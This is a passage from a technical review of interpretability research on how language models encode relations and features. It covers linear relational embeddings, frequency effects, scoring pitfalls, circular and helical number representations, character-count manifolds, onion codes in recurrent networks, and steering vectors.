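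Merullo and colleagues also looked for the preliminary stage, in which the subject becomes the top token. It was absent in three relations, including a person's nationality, where one subject can have several objects or several subjects can share an object. Constant offsets in word vectors also work poorly for these kinds of relation.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested offsets in different places. Merullo and colleagues added their vector in late layers, at the position where the model predicts the next word and where the state already resembles a prediction of the subject's name. Hernandez and colleagues' offset had to account for the whole change from an intermediate-layer state at the subject's position to the final state. The two studies even agree on past tenses, where the additive vector rarely worked but the affine map reached 95% faithfulness in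 GPT-J.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, split LREs into their two parts and recombined them. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public. One test involved 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They kept the constant b from the LRE for capitals but took the term β W s from the LRE for largest cities, and vice versa. They did the same with the sports that 24 athletes play and their positions. The table gives the number of correct answers:

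| Relation | Both parts from this relation | Matrix from the paired relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the matrix for largest cities with the constant for capitals still produced capitals. In these pairs of relations, the constant therefore mostly determines which relation is decoded, and the matrix mainly carries information about the subject into the output. This is close to adding a fixed vector for each relation, as with word embeddings, except that the subject's representation first undergoes a linear transformation.

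The matrices are only partly interchangeable. When Rohweder and colleagues used the matrix from a question about currencies, only 6 of the 12 correct capitals remained correct. They also chose β after looking at results for the same athletes and some of the same countries. Still, the experiment suggests that an affine map can beat an offset even if the matrices don't differ much between relations.

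### Frequency in the training text

If word statistics shape linear structure, relations whose pairs often occur together should be easier to decode linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo by counting how often each subject and object occur together in the training text. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with the causality of its LRE. Causality correlated less strongly with the model's accuracy on the questions (0.74) and with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

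They also estimated how many joint occurrences a relation needs before average causality exceeds 90%:

| Model | Average joint occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many as the larger one. The relationship between frequency and linearity already held early in training.

A model can learn a relation well without making it easy to edit linearly. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, a model answered 84% of the questions correctly, but edits based on the LRE succeeded only 44% of the time.

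Rohweder and colleagues' comparison of countries supports the same conclusion within a single relation. The LRE got the capital right for seven of the nine countries from the original data set, but for only five of the other 13, which appear less often in the text. OLMo itself got all 22 right. Some of the LRE's errors were famous cities connected to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

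Their correlations across relations are less clear. They counted the documents in OLMo's training data that mention both words of a pair, and this count correlated at only 0.46 with faithfulness across 28 relations. The number of documents mentioning the object alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57. The studies differ in their relations, counting methods and measures of linearity, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they leave it uncertain whether joint occurrence matters most.

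If the common-cause argument is right, we should expect a link with frequency, since skip-gram also fits frequent pairs best. But the link could arise even if the argument is wrong, because frequent pairs give a transformer more opportunities to learn to write the object into the subject's hidden state, whatever the geometry of word vectors trained on the same text.

### Predicting linearity without the relation

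Rohweder and colleagues propose that whether a relation decodes linearly depends mainly on what the subject's hidden state already contains, and less on the relation itself. In OLMo-3-7B, they found a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. Countries are closely associated with their capitals, whereas few people are known for who their father was.

To measure this, they built an "entity lens" from the prompt "{} is known for", with a name in place of the braces. For each country, they average the Jacobians at several other countries and apply this average to the difference between that country's hidden state and those of the others. They then use the unembedding to rank every token by the result. For Russia, this kind of readout should favour words such as "Kremlin", which distinguish it from Spain or Italy. They record where the model's own answer to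 the relation's question falls in this ranking. A relation scores well if its answers rank high for most subjects.

The lens works without a question about the relation or examples of its objects. Across the 28 relations about named things, the lens's score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LREs. Controlling for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens did not weaken the correlation.

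The exceptions include LREs for the gender of first names and the continent of landmarks, which were more faithful than the lens predicted because there are few answers to choose from. LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where nearly every subject has a different answer, were less faithful than predicted.

In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For GPT-J and one of the Qwen models, a simpler readout that applies the unembedding directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. The correlation also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For the same Qwen model, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across eight variants, which Rohweder and colleagues tried after the original prompt gave a low correlation. These results support the basic finding, that one can partly predict linearity without the relation, more strongly than they support the particular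 method.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on a related task, identifying which relation connects a subject and an object. They found that the contributions of individual attention heads were comparatively good inputs. The probes' accuracy varied with how specific a relation is, how well connected its subjects and objects are, and how widely the relevant signal is spread across heads. These results also suggest that linearity depends on more than the logical form of a relation.

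### What can inflate the scores

Most LRE studies count an answer as correct if its first token matches. This is a weak test for "person to university" because many university names begin with "University". OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, and an LRE can match that answer without any information about where a person studied.

Sometimes the first token has no content. OLMo's tokenizer separates the space before a year from its digits, so for presidents' birth and election years, both the model and the LRE predicted a space, and faithfulness was 100%. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. The correlation between faithfulness and the entity lens was 0.74 with this correction and would have been 0.42 without it.

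First-token scoring cannot explain the LREs' low scores for fathers. The 968 fathers' names in the data begin with only 400 different tokens, and this overlap mostly makes the task easier.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, avoided the problem by averaging hidden states over all the tokens of an answer. They used LREs to place things in hierarchies, such as Japan in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. With Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, the maps gave the right parent for 68% of places, 93% of organisations and 52% of research topics. This test is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary, because the only possible answers were candidate parents.

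Relations with few answers raise a different problem, because always guessing the same answer can score well. Merullo, Smith and colleagues left out the continents of landmarks because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. GPT-J placed about 800 of the 947 landmarks correctly, so at least about 69% of its correct answers must have been Antarctica. A map that always answered Antarctica would have beaten the LRE that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, which scored 56%.

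Researchers also tend to choose settings using the same subjects they score. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of β for each relation and kept the best combination. If every combination had a true faithfulness of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of the 36 would reach about 70% by luck with 24 subjects. The actual inflation is smaller because similar settings make similar errors. But some relations have only about 20 subjects, and the scored subjects included those used to build the map. Hernandez and colleagues tested on new subjects, but they also searched for the best layer and rank for each relation.

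A model can misidentify a subject from its name before it applies any relation. The data set lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top word in OLMo's readout was the beginning of "whistleblower", probably because a law firm called Thommessen advises on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout pointed to machining, where CNC is a common abbreviation. A low score in such cases may come from misidentifying the subject rather than from how the model stores the relation.

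### What a failed LRE leaves open

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, compared LREs with a trained linear probe. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B thousands of sentences and asked about each one's language, its tense, whether it was true and whether it stated an opinion. They trained the probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for the possible answers, using only the hidden state of the sentence without the question. This tests for something close to a form of relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues had studied. They proved that if one model has that property at its final layer, so does any other model that makes identical predictions.

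The table shows how well each method matched the model's most likely answers at a middle layer, as an F1 score (1 is a perfect match). The last column shows the score for a control probe trained on hidden states assigned to the wrong sentences.

| Question | Llama, trained probe | Gemma, trained probe | Gemma, LRE | Gemma, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
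| Truth | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Opinion or fact | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Tense is the clearest case of linear information that the LRE misses. A trained probe recovers tense from Gemma almost perfectly, although the LRE results alone would suggest that Gemma does not encode it linearly. The comparison between the two methods is not fair, because Valer and colleagues used five examples to build each LRE and thousands to train each probe, and the methods needed different prompts. However, the probe's advantage does not matter for showing that linear information is present.

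The results also varied with the model, the layer and the wording. Gemma's answers about language were much harder to recover than Llama's. Probes for language and tense did well in early layers, while those for truth and opinion improved towards the middle. Asking about the language in Spanish or Italian lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 points, but in Llama only Italian had a clear effect, of about 7 points. Changing the answers about truth from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" affected Gemma, especially in early layers, but hardly affected Llama. Hernandez and colleagues had found little effect when they rephrased four of their relations in GPT-J. For example, the faithfulness of the LRE for capitals stayed between 84% and 87%.

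Good matches also need checking. On the question about opinions, Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, and a constant can reproduce those without any linear structure in the hidden states. Valer and colleagues propose a collapse score to detect such cases. The score is 1 when the model's answer never varies, and Gemma scored 0.91 on this question.

An LRE has to predict a whole output state from slopes measured at a handful of subjects. It can fail because those slopes are unrepresentative, because β is wrong for that relation, or because the chosen state lacks the information. The LRE for company CEOs could fail for any of these reasons. Edits succeeded for 31% of companies, which suggests that the hidden state has some linear influence on the answer.

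A trained probe would be difficult to apply to CEOs, because nearly every company has a different one and a classifier cannot learn names that are missing from its training data. The probe would have to learn a general map from companies to names. Because the relation is so arbitrary, such a map exists only if the model has already encoded the CEO's name in the company's state in a consistent format. If GPT-J retrieves the name in later layers or at a later position, no decoder, linear or nonlinear, would find it in the company's state at layer 6.

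## Features that do not lie along a single direction

Other models also have circles like Gemma's circle of months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on one circle and the months on another, both in calendar order.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then looked for groups that trace a two-dimensional shape. They excluded shapes that split into two independent features, as latitude and longitude might, or into features that are never active together. When they ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by these criteria, the days came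 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic, which is unsurprising if the circles come from text statistics, as they do in word vectors.

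In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues then moved the starting day or month to a different point on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts. Doing this in early layers changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers use.

A circle with three values shows what this refutes. Suppose that a model stores three work shifts as follows:

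| Shift | Vector | Step to the next shift |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | (1, 0) | (−1.5, 0.87) |
| Evening | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, −1.73) |
| Night | (−0.5, −0.87) | (1.5, 0.87) |

Two linear probes recover the two coordinates perfectly. Each shift's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two, so a single cut-off can pick out any one shift. But "next shift", like "next season" in word vectors, has no constant offset, because its three steps add up to zero. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature has one direction, though it is consistent with the claim that linear probes can read every feature. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction, and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

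### Addition without turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B computes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 at layer 18 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. The model does this instead of turning the circle of months by half a revolution, which would be an obvious way to get the answer.

The evidence comes from experiments in which Feucht and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from one prompt to another. When they copied the part that holds the answer from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months gave February, and these transfers worked about as often as the model normally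 answers such questions correctly. A circular representation of the answer month appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

The addition does use circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic, not 12. It depends mostly on 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward network. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that network reduced it only to 86%. The circle of months represents the month the question starts from, but anyone inferring the algorithm from its shape would have got it wrong.

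### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found circles with these periods in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They model the hidden state for a number a as a matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, like a spring. The numbers 27 and 37 end in the same digit, so they are at the same point on the circle with period 10, but the straight component separates them.

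To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state, and measured how far the score of the correct answer rose:

| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The true hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight component | 6.83 |
| The state's nine strongest directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

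Removing the straight line from the helix leaves nearly all of its effect, so GPT-J adds mainly with the circles. But the helix is not a complete account of numbers, since it did worse than the nine strongest directions on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

Each of the helix's nine coordinates can be read linearly, but adding two numbers on a circle requires a nonlinear step. The cosine of a + b is cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, and no linear function of cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b gives these products. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this step mostly to GPT-J's feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18.

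### Counting characters

To predict text with a fixed line width, a model has to know when the next word will not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found that the model does not represent the number of characters so far in the line along a single direction. After the first layer, a linear probe for this count explained 98.5% of the variance, which would normally pass as good evidence for a single direction, but the average hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. Replacing one count's average with another's, within those six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line.

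A curve has an advantage over a line because attention compares positions through dot products. If the model stored a count c and a line width w as multiples of one direction, their dot product would be proportional to c · w, which is largest for the largest count, whatever the width. The dot product of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points coincide. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other, so that the score peaks when a particular number of characters remains. The model then places the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear cut-off can separate the cases that need a new line from those that don't.

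Directions can also describe the curve. Ten dictionary features cover overlapping ranges of counts, with about two active at a time, and their weighted sums trace nearly the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equally valid.

### Codes by magnitude

Circles, helices and curves all leave linear readout intact. A code by magnitude can defeat it. Suppose that a network has to remember three letters, each A or B, using only one direction. It counts A as +1 and B as −1, and multiplies the first letter by 4, the second by 2 and the third by 1. The sequence ABA becomes 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. The eight possible sequences are:

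| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |

The first letter is A if the number is positive and B if it is negative. No single cut-off separates A from B for the second letter, because it is A at 7 and 5, B at 3 and 1, and A again at −1 and −3. A decoder therefore has to work in steps. Given the number 3, for example, it takes the first letter to be A because 3 is positive. It then subtracts 4, which leaves −1, so the second letter is B. Finally, it adds 2, which leaves 1, so the third letter is A.

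Linear readout fails here because several items share one direction at the same time. Using magnitude would not by itself cause this failure, since a linear code also uses magnitude, for example to represent how strongly a feature is present.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a code in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that reads a sequence into a single hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat up to nine random symbols. They then tried to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence, on three assumptions about how the network stores them. The table shows how often the edits worked:

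| Size of hidden state | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | A magnitude for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly, so they had stored the symbols, but neither linear edit worked on them. Probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed at size 64, even with a hidden layer. A decoder succeeded by producing one symbol at a time and feeding each one back in. Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion, whose outer layers must be peeled off to reach the inner ones.

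The magnitude edit also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not show that a network uses the onion code. The evidence for the onion code comes from the small networks, where the magnitude edit works and the linear edits fail. Space was scarce in those networks because nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 dimensions available, while the onion code needs only 30 directions.

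Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, though they suspect that similar codes could arise there. A transformer has less need for such a code in this task because attention gives it access to each earlier symbol. Its normalisation steps also remove the overall length of the hidden state, but they preserve differences in scale between the state's parts.

Transformers do use magnitude in simpler ways. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that receive no explicit information about word order. In these models, the variance of the attention output shrinks along the text, so it indicates position. This happens even before training and persists afterward. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) links magnitude to a word's depth in the grammatical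 structure of its sentence, but only as a working hypothesis that may not apply to models with RMSNorm.

A third case, from *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), involves the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. The model processed sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the hidden state stayed close to one day's direction from the centre of the circle but moved inwards, by an average of 21–27% at an even split. In each of these transformer cases, magnitude encodes one graded quantity, unlike in an onion code, where several items share a direction.

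### Where a single steering vector fails

Adding the difference between two days' average hidden states to the first day's average gives exactly the second day's average, but adding only part of the difference can give a state far from any day's average. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre and about 0.8 from the nearest day.

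Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared such straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in Llama 3.1 8B, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. They scored each path by how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering (lower is better):

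| Feature | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Letters and ages do not form a closed loop, so the problem is not limited to circles. In all four cases, distance along the curve was also a better predictor than straight-line distance of how much the model's natural outputs differed. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distance along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distance.

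The smooth path does not imply that the points between days represent anything in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. They also examined hidden states from nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text. After they removed the shift that each context adds to all the days alike, these states formed seven clusters too.

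The gaps between weekdays on the circle would be a natural place to represent time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" moves the state towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A single vector can therefore steer the time of day, even though the weekdays lie on a circle.

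For broader behaviours, researchers usually have no curve to follow, so they average the differences between hidden states for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, and add the result to the residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way and when the two groups of hidden states were well separated along the steering direction.

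The first predictor is the looser version of the offset claim, applied to hidden states instead of word vectors. The three steps between work shifts are an extreme case of its failure, because they average to zero and leave no vector to add. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a behaviour's representation is too nonlinear for one direction to approximate. The correlations are consistent with that explanation, but also with a behaviour that mixes several linear features, or with example answers that differ in irrelevant ways.

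### Are these exceptions?

Beaglehole and others extracted linear representations for over 500 concepts in large models, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Engels and colleagues searched systematically for multi-dimensional features and were surprised to find so few they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them. Even the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues used linear codes when they had enough capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

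Csordás and colleagues object that the field is converging on methods that can only find linear solutions. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives this some support. It lists 11 papers with supporting examples and six with counterexamples, but nearly 40 that assume the hypothesis in order to justify linear tools. The 500 concepts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their representations are linear subspaces, and a circle lies in a linear subspace too. Researchers would have classed the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a linear feature if they had relied on the probe and not examined the shape of the representation.

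The objection is stronger for magnitude codes than for circles. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods look for linear structure, yet they led researchers to the circles and curves, so the small number of these discoveries is at least weak evidence that such features are uncommon. An onion code would leave no such trace, and a linear probe would fail just as it would if the information were missing. Lee and colleagues' survey lists some relations, such as company to CEO, as "representation not found". Nothing suggests that onion codes explain those failures, but linear tools could not rule it out. No one can yet say what share of a model's features is linear, because no complete list of features exists.

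### What offsets would have led one to expect

Someone who knew only the arithmetic of king and queen would probably have expected numbers, ages and character counts to lie on straight lines, with the same offset from each value to the next. That expectation would have been partly right for numbers, whose helix has a straight component, but it would have missed the circles that models mainly use for addition. The probe for character counts would have seemed to confirm a straight line. For days and months, the expectation would have been entirely wrong.

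Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors arrange months in a circle and years along a curve, which could have corrected some of these expectations. But a table with one vector per word never has to store a sequence in a single vector, so it could not have revealed the onion code. It also has no entry for how many characters precede a word on its line, or for how much certainty a sentence expresses that a flight leaves on Monday.
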